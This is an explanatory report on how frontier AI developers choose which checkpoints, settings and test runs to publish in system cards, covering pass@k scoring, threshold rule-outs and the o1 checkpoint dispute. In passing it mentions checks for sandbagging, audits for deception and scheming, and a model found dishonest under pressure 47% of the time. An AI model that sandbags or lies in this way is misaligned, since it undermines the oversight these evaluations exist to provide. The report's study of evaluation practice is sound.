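# Checkpoint selection and rerun choice in frontier model capability assessments

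## What is being tested when a frontier model is assessed?

A company that trains a large AI model saves many versions of it during training and can run the same test on each version many times. Checkpoint selection is the choice of which saved version a published result describes, and rerun choice is the choice of which runs of the test count towards that result. Both choices shape the published results for frontier models, the most capable systems of their day. Developers of these models use test results to advertise what a model can do and to decide what protections it needs before release. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, companies were still doing much of this testing internally in November 2026.

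A model's name usually covers several checkpoints, and a score reported under that name, such as 62%, usually involves several runs of the test. A reader who sees the score beside the name will probably assume that one model was tested once.

### One training effort, many checkpoints

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that its developer adjusts step by step during training. A checkpoint, which some developers call a "snapshot", is a copy of all the weights at one point in that process.

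Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Commercial developers describe this process only in outline, so openly documented models are the best guide to its stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes three stages: general pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), training on 100 billion tokens of more specialised data, and training on 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to handle long documents. These stages produce a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

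Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The order varies between developers. Of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through the stages in the order above, while Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before preference training and a further alignment stage at the end.

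Developers can also post-train one base model in several ways. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) covers 13 checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3, made up of the base model and 12 checkpoints derived from it. Three come from a line of models trained to reason at length before answering, three from a line trained for ordinary conversation, and six from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The conversational line starts from the first checkpoint of the reasoning line.

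Those 13 are only the versions at the end of a stage, and many more exist in between. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents a small research run in which the training software saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates during supervised fine-tuning, every 500 during preference training and every 200 steps during reinforcement learning.

Frontier developers also produce two kinds of checkpoint that matter for safety testing. A helpful-only model is a version that has not been trained to refuse requests. Testers want one because a model's refusal to explain how to culture a pathogen doesn't show whether it knows how. A release candidate is a checkpoint that the developer intends to deploy unless late testing rules it out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists both kinds among the versions the company tested, along with several safety-trained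 snapshots from earlier in training.

So "the model" can mean any of these. It can also mean a product, which may include safeguards outside the weights, in separate software that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable is on general sale with extra blocks on high-risk biology and cybersecurity work, while Mythos goes to vetted users with some of those blocks relaxed. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes the same arrangement for their successors. A helpful-only model, by contrast, shares a name and most of its training with the released product but has different weights. Developers deliberately keep this version from the public, even though it is the best one for testing what dangerous things a model could do.

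### From a checkpoint to a score

A test, or benchmark, is a set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each answer succeeds. An attempt is one try at one task. A run is one pass of a model through the whole test under fixed settings, so a run of a 500-task test contains 500 attempts.

Many current tests ask a model to carry out tasks such as repairing a program, searching the web or breaking into a practice server. To do this, the model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop, returning the result of each action to it until it stops. A scaffold is also called a harness, although Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "evaluation harness" for the separate system that assigns the tasks and grades them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as one model paired with one scaffold. By that definition,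 a score on an agentic test measures the model and scaffold together.

Other settings matter too. Many models have a fast mode and a mode in which they reason at length before answering, and testers can run either. Hardware can also affect scores. Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points on one coding test between the setups with the most and least computing resources.

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it failed with that prompt and scaffold, and a more persistent tester may do better. In the system card for its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) therefore described its tests for dangerous capabilities as a lower bound on the risk, even after custom training, scaffolding and prompting.

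Scores also vary between identical runs, often by a few percentage points, because the model picks its words partly at random and a small early difference can change the rest of the attempt. The most common way to summarise repeated runs is pass@1, the probability that a task is solved in a single attempt, averaged over tasks. Other measures include pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all *k* succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k on the grounds that a business needs an agent that works every time. In programming, one success among several attempts may be enough, because the user can run the code and discard what fails.

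Suppose a model solves a task in 3 of 10 attempts. Its pass@1 on that task is 30%. For larger *k*, the standard method imagines drawing *k* of the recorded attempts at random. With *m* attempts, of which *c* succeeded, the estimates for a single task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

where $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to pick *b* things out of *a*. There are 120 ways to pick three attempts out of ten. In 35 of them all three are failures, so pass@3 is 85/120, or about 71%. In exactly one of them all three are successes, so pass^3 is 1/120, or about 0.8%. With *k* = 5 the two figures are 92% and zero.

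In its own illustration, Anthropic uses a shortcut and raises the success rate to the power *k*. Here that would give 2.7% for pass^3 (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The equivalent calculation for pass@3 would give 66% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). These figures are exact if 30% is the true rate. When 30% is an estimate from ten attempts, the shortcut is on average too high for pass^k and too low for pass@k. The counting formulas avoid this bias.

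All of these numbers come from the same ten attempts, and a developer could truthfully report 92%, 71%, 30% or 0.8%, provided the figure is labelled correctly. The measures also give different information about a whole test. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every task half the time. If each model gets three attempts per task and needs only one success, the first stays at 50% while the second rises to 87.5%.

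### How many numbers could fill one cell?

Suppose a developer needs to report a single score for its new model on a test. It has 6 checkpoints worth testing, 3 scaffolds and 2 reasoning settings, which makes 36 configurations. Running each one 5 times produces 180 scores, and every score is a genuine result for a configuration that goes by the model's name.

Six checkpoints is a reasonable guess. According to a passage of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the danger tests on that model covered at least four: two partially trained snapshots, the final one and a helpful-only one. The figure of 180 counts only single-run scores. Five runs of one configuration yield five such scores, an average, and a pass@k and a pass^k for each *k* from 2 to 5, which makes 14 figures per configuration and 504 in all.

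The 180 are not equally good candidates. A helpful-only checkpoint doesn't belong in a table of what customers will get, and a score from halfway through training is weak evidence about the finished product. A developer can also set a rule that leaves exactly one number, for example "final checkpoint, standard scaffold, longer reasoning, average of five runs". The count therefore measures how much freedom there was to choose. Showing that anybody used that freedom requires separate evidence: a record of the other runs, a statement by the developer, or a published score that a later test of the released version fails to match with no other explanation.

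### Two uses of a score

Developers publish most of these results in a system card (some say "model card"), the report that accompanies a model and describes its testing and safety. These cards cover many topics. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October 2026 update, has sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), health, hallucinations and whether the model obeys restrictions. Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report on all its models together, and uses each new card to explain how the new model changes that overall risk assessment.

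The safety part of the assessment centres on the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer has defined in advance and tied to some consequence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce world-class experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Neither definition includes a test score, so staff must judge whether the scores, expert trials and other evidence amount to the defined ability. If they conclude that the evidence does not, because the results stay below a set level, that finding is called a rule-out.

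The consequences of crossing a risk threshold have changed. OpenAI's 2024 rules barred the sale of any model that its staff rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, and barred further development of any model rated above "high". By late 2026, crossing a threshold led mainly to stronger protection. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes findings from OpenAI's card that put both models at Critical, the company's top level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Safeguards are still a burden. Anthropic's safeguards for CB-1 include classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, a bounty programme for jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights. The classifiers sometimes block harmless requests from paying customers.

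This gives a developer opposite incentives. A high score helps it in a product announcement. As Bjarnason and colleagues point out, a reported improvement of 3% might be enough to make a customer adopt a new model. In a danger assessment, a low score may let the developer avoid safeguards, access restrictions or a delay. A developer that wanted to make its model look better would therefore pick from the top of the 180 for the announcement and from the bottom for the danger assessment.

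One document can assess the same skill as both a benefit and a danger. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences, includes "Beneficial Capability Evaluations", which cover medicinal chemistry and genomics, and danger tests on virology and laboratory protocols. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 claims gains in scientific reasoning and also reports that the model falls short of CB-2. These two statements are compatible, since general scientific skill is not the ability to replace a weapons expert, but they give the tester different incentives.

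The rules give developers a motive to prefer low scores by attaching burdens to high ones, but it is uncertain how strong that motive is, and the rules don't show that anyone has acted on it. Its strength also varies. Anthropic remarks that the exact moment a model crosses a threshold matters less once the safeguards for that threshold are in place. In 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 the stronger protections without having established that the model needed them, because it could not rule out the danger. The motive should be strongest just below a threshold for which the developer has not yet prepared.

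### Who reads the results

Different readers see different shares of the 180. The people inside the company who decide on release see the most. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had one team write a capability report and a second team criticise it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer then made the decision, and the board also received the scores. At OpenAI in 2024, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and set the risk level. Outside evaluators, including research nonprofits and government institutes, run their own tests on whatever version the developer gives them. Anthropic says it has them test different iterations of a model, with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Regulators became involved more recently, through California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Everyone else, including corporate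 buyers, journalists and academics, has the system card.

Hidden selection means reporting one result chosen from several without telling the reader how many there were or what the others were. The same selection can be hidden from one reader but not from another. A board member who has the scores of every checkpoint can ask why the model card shows only one of them, while a customer who has only the card cannot tell whether there were others.

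## Which checkpoints do developers test, and which results do they publish?

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each state in their system cards which checkpoints they tested and which ones the published scores describe. These statements are usually a sentence or two long, and their wording changes from one model to the next. All three test versions they never release. Otherwise, their practices differ, and so does how much readers can find out about them.

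### Testing starts before the model is finished

For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic tested "multiple" safety-trained checkpoints, "multiple" helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. It generally ran every test on each checkpoint, with and without extended reasoning where possible. Anthropic gives no exact count, but "multiple" means at least two, so there were at least five checkpoints. Testing each in both reasoning modes would make about ten configurations, not counting repeated runs.

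Anthropic said it tested models during training to see how dangerous abilities developed. Early testing also lets developers fix problems. Anthropic's specialists gave the results of their harmful-request tests to the fine-tuning team, which improved later versions. A developer that tested only the finished model would have fewer scores to choose from, but would discover problems late. Careful testing therefore produces many unpublished scores, and their existence is not evidence of cherry-picking.

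OpenAI described a similar routine in April 2025 for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. It ran what it calls scalable tests during training and on intermediate checkpoints from post-training, then ran a final automated round on the launch candidates. Tests that depend on people are harder to repeat at the last minute. In one exercise, human testers compared anonymous answers from several models side by side and picked the least safe. OpenAI supplied several checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini during the exercise and pooled the results, so the safety rating it published for o3 combines results from several near-final versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from production. Their system card describes how the company worked in 2025 and is not evidence of how it tested GPT-6.

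xAI, the developer of the Grok models, also tests as it trains. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes safety evaluations throughout the training process, both with a single agent and with several agents working together.

### What the people who decide get to see

Some checkpoints of Claude Opus 4 did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on hacking or working autonomously. Anyone who looked only at the final model's scores could have missed an ability that another checkpoint had. Anthropic therefore compiled every checkpoint's scores into an internal capabilities report. The report went to the chief executive, the safety officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

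The internal report gives the highest score that any checkpoint achieved on each test. If one checkpoint scores 70% on biology and 40% on hacking, and another scores 55% and 60%, the report shows 70% and 60%, although no single checkpoint achieved both. Anthropic calls this approach conservative, though it's debatable whether the highest score is the right one to use. The final model is one of the checkpoints in the report, so the highest internal score on a test can't be lower than the final model's score. The public card doesn't include the difference between the two.

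Anthropic kept the approach for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 but described the testing differently. It used both reasoning modes only for "the best performing snapshots", and it sampled each checkpoint several times on agentic tests. This looks like a sensible way to reduce testing, but it adds a round of selection. A checkpoint that does poorly at first is not tested in the other mode, where it might do better, and Anthropic does not explain how it decided which checkpoints had performed best. In describing the decision, Anthropic names the chief executive and the safety officer as recipients of the capability report but does not mention the board or the trust. This may only be a shorter summary of the same procedure.

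For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic had a model check 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from dangerous-capability tests on several checkpoints for refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), according to a passage of the model's card that thezvi quotes. This matters when comparing checkpoints because a low score might mean that a model was unwilling rather than unable to do the task.

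Anthropic had changed its description again by June 2026. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that it generally evaluates several checkpoints and bases its final judgement on the release candidates and on trends during training. Staff write up their findings, collect internal criticism and pass both to the safety officer, who makes the decision. Neither this passage nor the card's short section on model evaluations repeats the statement that every score by every checkpoint goes into one report. The omission alone doesn't show that Anthropic gave up the practice.

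Developers base some decisions about one model partly on tests of another. In its Transparency Hub, a set of public summaries, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests. Opus 5.5 did not reach the higher thresholds for weapons and autonomy, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 doesn't reach them either. This inference is reasonable if the ranking is right, but any effect of checkpoint selection on the Opus 5.5 assessment carries over to Sonnet 5.5.

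Other developers disclose less about this stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results for o3 and o4-mini and found both below the "High" threshold in all three risk categories. OpenAI does not say in its description of the review whether the group saw every checkpoint's scores or only a selection. xAI does not say in its cards for Grok 4.20 and the earlier Grok 4 Fast who made the release decision or what information they had.

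### What the public sees

In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic's rule was to publish results from the final, deployed model unless the card specified otherwise. Anthropic kept that general rule for Opus 4.5 but made a large exception for many of the tests for dangerous capabilities, where it reported the result from the highest-scoring checkpoint.

Anthropic disclosed that it picks the highest score among its checkpoints, which is direct evidence of selection. Commercial incentives would predict the opposite, because a higher score makes the model look more dangerous. Anthropic did not disclose how many checkpoints it chose from or what the others scored.

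The exception also means that one document follows two rules. The Opus 4.5 card has separate chapters on dangers and on general capabilities, which Anthropic had left to its launch announcements for the previous five cards. Both chapters include results from SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, and LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, so a reader who compares the chapters may be comparing different checkpoints. The word "many" doesn't identify which tests the exception covers, so the reader has to look for a note at each result.

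The choice of checkpoint matters most when scores are near a threshold, because a gap of a few points between the strongest checkpoint and the released one can then determine whether the tests are enough on their own to rule out a capability. On tests of autonomous research, for example, Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set as the limit for a straightforward rule-out. Anthropic therefore also relied on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom believed it could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

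xAI has moved towards the released model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) attributes all its results to a near-final checkpoint, without explaining what changed between that version and the one on sale. Seven months later, for Grok 4.20, xAI reported the final deployed checkpoint unless it stated otherwise. It left a different gap, however. Customers can use Grok 4.20 as a single agent or in a multi-agent mode, and the scores for biology, chemistry, hacking and manipulation cover the single agent only. If several agents together are better at hacking than one, those scores understate what the product can do. The card gives a reason for omitting the multi-agent version from a test of honesty, where the test's instructions interfere with those of the individual agents, but none for omitting it from the danger tests.

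A developer can also avoid the choice by publishing results for more than one version. OpenAI did this for o3 on several biology tests. On a set of questions about planning biological attacks, the helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% in every category, while the launch candidates consistently refused the operational planning steps. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the median expert scored 42%, and the only o3 or o4-mini version OpenAI tested that did better was a helpful-only o3 with web access. If OpenAI had published results only for its launch candidates, readers would not have known that any version beat the median expert.

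Later Anthropic cards also include some helpful-only results. The Claude Opus 5.5 card includes one from a simulated covert influence campaign, in which the helpful-only version did better than Claude Opus 5 but slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

The table sets out the statements side by side.

| Developer and model | Checkpoints tested | What decision-makers saw | What the card shows | Wording |
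|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Several safety-trained, several helpful-only, final release candidate | All scores by any checkpoint | Deployed model by default | "results from the final, deployed model unless otherwise specified" |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | Intermediate post-trained checkpoints, helpful-only versions, launch candidates | Test results; no detail on which checkpoints | Launch candidates and helpful-only versions; some pooled or earlier checkpoints | "a final automated eval sweep on the launch candidates" |
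| xAI, Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | One near-final checkpoint | No description | The near-final checkpoint | "conducted on a near-final release checkpoint" |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Same three kinds as Opus 4 | All scores by any checkpoint | Deployed model by default; highest-scoring checkpoint on many danger tests | "measure whichever snapshot scored highest" |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Versions throughout training; number not given | No description | Deployed checkpoint by default | "reported on the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated" |
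| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Several; number not given | Staff findings, based on release candidates and trends in training | Final checkpoint by default, as either product | "from the final snapshots of Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5" |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights but have different safeguards, so knowing that a score comes from the final checkpoint is no longer enough to tell what was tested. When Fable 5's classifiers detect cybersecurity work, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer in its place. Fable 5's scores on hacking tests therefore largely measure Opus 4.8 and are about the same as that model's, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on tests such as writing exploits. Anthropic chooses between the two products based on the context of each test and commits to labeling which one it used.

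In his review of the system card for the newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, thezvi found no meaningful differences in the opening section on training. The equivalent section of the June card contained the rule about final checkpoints, so the rule has probably stayed the same.

The columns of a results table can follow different rules, which also complicates comparisons between models. OpenAI warns in the o3 card that its figures for models already on sale, such as o1, come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures published at launch. For other companies' models, Anthropic mostly uses results published by those companies or public leaderboards, and sometimes runs the tests itself. It doesn't control how a competitor chose its checkpoint or how many runs produced the competitor's published score.

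Labels can at least help readers interpret such a comparison. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives Anthropic's results on a test of rediscovering 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% "with safeguards disabled". Customers can see from the label that the Opus 5.5 score isn't for the version they can use.

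### Which version outsiders receive

Outside evaluators need time before a release, so they often test an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI gave its assessors early checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini as well as the launch candidates. The research nonprofit METR spent 15 days on the early checkpoints. It estimated that o3 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. OpenAI includes that estimate in its system card as a result for o3, although it notes that METR had earlier checkpoints.

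xAI gave outsiders an early version of Grok 4.20 to test its refusals and to audit it for deception and scheming. Its own scores on those subjects, in the same card, belong to the final version. The card contains no findings from the outside tests, so a reader cannot use them to check xAI's numbers or to see whether the two versions behaved differently.

Outside groups still test some of the newest models before release. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all did so for the model underlying Mythos 5.2. Different checkpoints of Claude Opus 4 were strongest in different domains, so an earlier checkpoint is not always weaker. An outside test of an early checkpoint could therefore overstate the released model's ability in one domain and understate it in another. This possibility is also relevant to the dispute over OpenAI's o1 model.

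### What a reader can work out

Settings are the easiest choice for readers to identify, because developers often publish results for several settings side by side. For Opus 4, Anthropic reports that 97.92% of responses to harmful requests were harmless in standard mode and 98.94% with extended reasoning. The "overall" figure of 98.43% is the average of the two. With additional safeguards, the rates were 98.39% and 99.13%, respectively.

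xAI also chose the less flattering of two figures as its main result on one test of Grok 4 Fast. The test measures whether a model lies under pressure, and the version with reasoning was dishonest 47% of the time. xAI notes that adding a line to the model's instructions telling it to be truthful lowers this to 21%, but it put the 47% in its table because the deployed product lacks that line.

Corrections sometimes reveal that a developer chose among several settings. Effort settings control how extensively a model reasons. The Fable 5 card originally listed "max" as the effort level at which the model performed best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic changed this to "high". So Anthropic had compared several effort levels on this test, and the highest was not the best.

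The number of runs is harder to find, and developers give more detail for some tests than for others. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic says it ran 61 harmful and 61 permitted coding requests ten times each, and that an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 54 scenarios. For o3, OpenAI made 16 attempts at each of its hacking challenges, reported pass@12, and compared that result with its danger thresholds. On the professional-level challenges, o3 scored 59%.

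Even with those numbers, the o3 result is ambiguous. OpenAI writes that it recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt) but doesn't explain what the sets were. Suppose the model solved a challenge once in 16 attempts. A random 12 of those attempts would include the success three times out of four, so the usual formula gives 75%. If "best set" means the most favourable 12 attempts, the figure is 100%. It could also mean the best of several batches with different prompts or scaffolds, and readers would then need to know how many batches there were. Both methods favour a higher score, and so a more cautious danger assessment, but they don't give the same number.

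xAI doesn't state the number of runs in either card. The scores offer a weak clue. CyBench, a hacking test, has 40 tasks, and Grok 4 Fast's score of 30% is exactly 12 of them. The Grok 4.20 card gives 0.43 for Grok 4 and 0.53 for Grok 4.20, which match 17 and 21 tasks after rounding. A single run would produce such figures, but averages over several runs can land on them too.

OpenAI calculates 95% confidence intervals for pass@1 by repeatedly drawing at random from its recorded attempts at each problem and recomputing the score. These intervals show how much luck affects one checkpoint's score, but not how the other checkpoints scored. OpenAI warns that they can be too narrow on small tests, especially when the model solves a problem nearly always or nearly never. If a model failed all four of its attempts at a problem, every redraw also consists of four failures, so the problem adds nothing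 to the width of the interval. Anthropic prints margins of error for Opus 4's harmful-request results, but its Transparency Hub gives none for the capability index scores of Sonnet 5.5 (167.93) and Opus 5.5 (169.12).

Those scores are mostly missing, as is the number of checkpoints. Anthropic's "multiple" means at least two, but xAI's "throughout its training process" doesn't give even a minimum. OpenAI's pooled safety rating could cover two versions of o3 or ten. Developers also explain only some of their checkpoint choices. Anthropic explained why it compiled every score for its decision-makers, and publishing results from the deployed model hardly needs a reason. xAI gave no reason for testing Grok 4 Fast on a near-final checkpoint. It may have run out of time before the launch, or the last changes may have been too small to justify another round of tests. The model card doesn't contain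 enough information to tell which explanation is right, or to rule out that xAI preferred the earlier scores.

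## Can an earlier checkpoint stand in for the released model?

An earlier checkpoint can stand in for the released model if the training between them was too slight to change the test's conclusion. Developers have often asserted that the training was this slight, but they have seldom published figures that would let readers check. In the best-documented dispute, OpenAI tested its o1 model for dangerous capabilities using a version that it then trained further before release.

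### The dispute over o1

OpenAI released o1 and its system card on 5 December 2024, three months after o1-preview, a preliminary model. In the card's opening sections, OpenAI described the results as covering the whole o1 family and warned that the production model's scores might differ slightly, but it named no checkpoints.

Oddly, o1 did worse than the older o1-preview on OpenAI's test of more than a hundred challenges from hacking competitions. Each model had 12 attempts at each challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. On that measure, o1 solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the university ones and 13% of the professional ones, compared with 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview.

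The analyst Dylan Patel asked publicly what OpenAI had done to make its new model worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the tests had not used the release version, and admitted to being unsure why the company hadn't communicated this better. Roon wrote in another post that OpenAI had run the danger tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon added that rapid progress meant the company had to write system cards more often, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous rather than to show off its abilities.

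In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi argued that a system card should establish whether the model about to be released is dangerous, and that OpenAI had published a weaker model's results under the stronger model's name. He also found no sign that OpenAI had tested o1 pro, a more powerful version, and thought many of the scores were too low to be credible even for an earlier checkpoint. On 11 December he sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results described the released model. Two days later he had received no substantive answer.

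On 19 December, OpenAI added a passage to the card attributing each part of the testing to either a "near-final" checkpoint or the one released on 5 December. Other parts of the card complicate that division.

| Tests | Version named on 19 December | What the rest of the card adds |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations, bias | Release version | The main refusal scores are the same as in the original card |
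| Safety of the model's written reasoning | Release version | The check for deception used answers from o1-preview |
| Performance in other languages | Release version | Nothing further |
| External red teaming (open-ended probing by outside experts) | Near-final checkpoint | Experts used various snapshots between October and early December |
| Preparedness tests for dangerous capabilities | Near-final checkpoint | OpenAI also tested a research-only version without the final safety training |

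The new passage showed that thezvi was partly wrong. He had dismissed the refusal scores as results for another checkpoint, but they came from the release version. The main scores match those in the original card, so OpenAI probably hadn't rerun the tests in response to the criticism. He had also exempted the outside experts' reports from his complaint and assumed that METR had the finished o1, but OpenAI describes METR's version as an earlier checkpoint. He was right about the most important tests, though, because every result under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for rating catastrophic risks, came from a model that customers never used.

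The correction also seems to contain a mistake. OpenAI lists the reasoning-safety tests under the release version, but in the section on those tests it describes running its deception monitor on about 100,000 answers from o1-preview, a model from three months earlier. The monitor flagged 0.17% of the answers, and OpenAI presents this as a rate for o1.

OpenAI "determined" that its older results on dangerous capabilities still applied because the base model was the same and later training had brought incremental improvements in following instructions and output formats. This is hard to reconcile with its explanation of the hacking scores, which it attributes largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. The tested checkpoint was weak at a skill that OpenAI later improved, so the released o1 was probably better at hacking than the published scores suggest. Roon called the released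 model better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

A higher hacking score might not have changed the decision. OpenAI had rated o1-preview "low" for cybersecurity with a score of 25% on the university challenges. If later training had brought o1 back to that level, its score would have almost doubled, but its rating would have stayed the same. Even a rise to "medium" would not have blocked the release. A one-level rise in persuasion or weapons of mass destruction would have, because o1 was already at "medium" in both, the highest level at which OpenAI's rules allowed a release. OpenAI published no results in any category that would show how much the release version differed from the earlier checkpoint.

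There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the near-final checkpoint because its scores were low. The low scores embarrassed the company, and Roon's explanation was a lack of time. Some of OpenAI's other choices made the model look more dangerous. Its safety group rated the research-only version and, as a precaution, gave the safety-trained version the same ratings. In a chart of agentic tasks, OpenAI plotted whichever of the two versions had done better. Still, the company writes that its testing included "a final sweep before model launch". If that sweep covered the release version, OpenAI had more relevant scores and left them out. The sweep may equally have covered only the near-final checkpoint.

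The answer thezvi had asked for was also out of date when it came. OpenAI had launched an improved o1 two days earlier, on 17 December, and the card does not cover that version, according to a footnote.

### The Financial Times report

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported similar complaints from people who had worked on OpenAI's tests. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (11 April 2025) summarised the main claim, that OpenAI used to allow months for safety testing and now allowed days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for the upcoming o3.

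A former member of OpenAI's technical staff also criticised the use of checkpoints, calling it "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated", according to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI responded that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, the company also defends its testing of "near final" models and points to its automated tools.

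Neither side supplied a measurement. The former employee stated a principle, and the accounts of the report don't name a model whose danger rating would have changed. OpenAI's reply could be true of the weights but misleading about behaviour. The two o1 checkpoints shared a base model and differed by a little post-training. Many engineers would call them nearly identical, yet Roon advised users to disregard the published scores because the released version was better. A developer can test the claim by running the same automated tests on both versions and publishing the difference. OpenAI had the means to do this, and its final automated round on the launch candidates for o3 and o4-mini partly answers the criticism for those models.

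Automated tests don't cover everything, though. OpenAI had committed to testing customised versions of its models, for example by fine-tuning one on biological data to see how much help it could give someone determined to misuse it. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini includes a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o, but none for newer models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that if the company was not keeping its commitment, the public deserved to know. The gap between an older model and the newer one it stood in for is much bigger than the gap between one o1 checkpoint and the next, so a reply about near-identical checkpoints does not address this problem.

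### The case for testing early

The best argument for using an earlier checkpoint is that it gives evaluators more time, which good testing requires. With a simple scaffold, METR's o1 checkpoint did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model already on sale. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having it choose among six options at each step, and the same checkpoint performed about as well as people given two hours per task. Even then, METR estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly. An evaluator who received the final model two days before launch might have stopped at the first result. The error from hurried elicitation could easily have been larger than the error from testing a slightly older version.

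According to OpenAI's summary of METR's work on o3, METR also believes that testing a model only after training gives outsiders limited assurance, and that testing during development may be important.

To rule out a danger in the released model, a tester who used an earlier checkpoint needs a safety buffer, which is the distance between the measured score and the score at which the developer could no longer rule the danger out. Call that limit *T* and the early checkpoint's score *s*. Let *e* be the most that better elicitation could add to the score, and *g* the most that the remaining training could add. The early result supports a rule-out of the final model if

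$$s + e + g < T$$

Suppose that *T* is 50%, the early checkpoint scores 25%, and better elicitation could add at most 10 percentage points. If later training can add at most another 10, the final model could reach 45%, and the rule-out holds. If later training can add 20, the final model could reach 55%, and the early score does not support the rule-out.

The argument therefore needs a defensible upper bound on *g*, a buffer larger than that bound plus *e*, and a new test whenever the developer trains the model more, or differently, than the bound allows for.

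**How much can later training add?** OpenAI gave no figure for *g* when it carried over o1's results. It described the later training as incremental, which doesn't establish how much that training could change a hacking score. A small amount of post-training can raise the score a lot if it removes an obstacle that was hiding existing skill. For example, a model that could otherwise exploit a server will fail the test if it keeps formatting its commands wrongly. Training it to format them correctly may add many points without adding any knowledge of hacking. METR's estimate that most failures were spurious suggests that the o1 checkpoint had such hidden skill.

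The stage of training matters too. Two checkpoints from late in pretraining would probably behave much alike if they received the same post-training. Missing the last part of post-training is more likely to matter, because that is where a model may learn to use tools and persist with long tasks. The description "90% of the way through training" is therefore ambiguous, since the remaining 10% could be the part that makes the model a competent agent.

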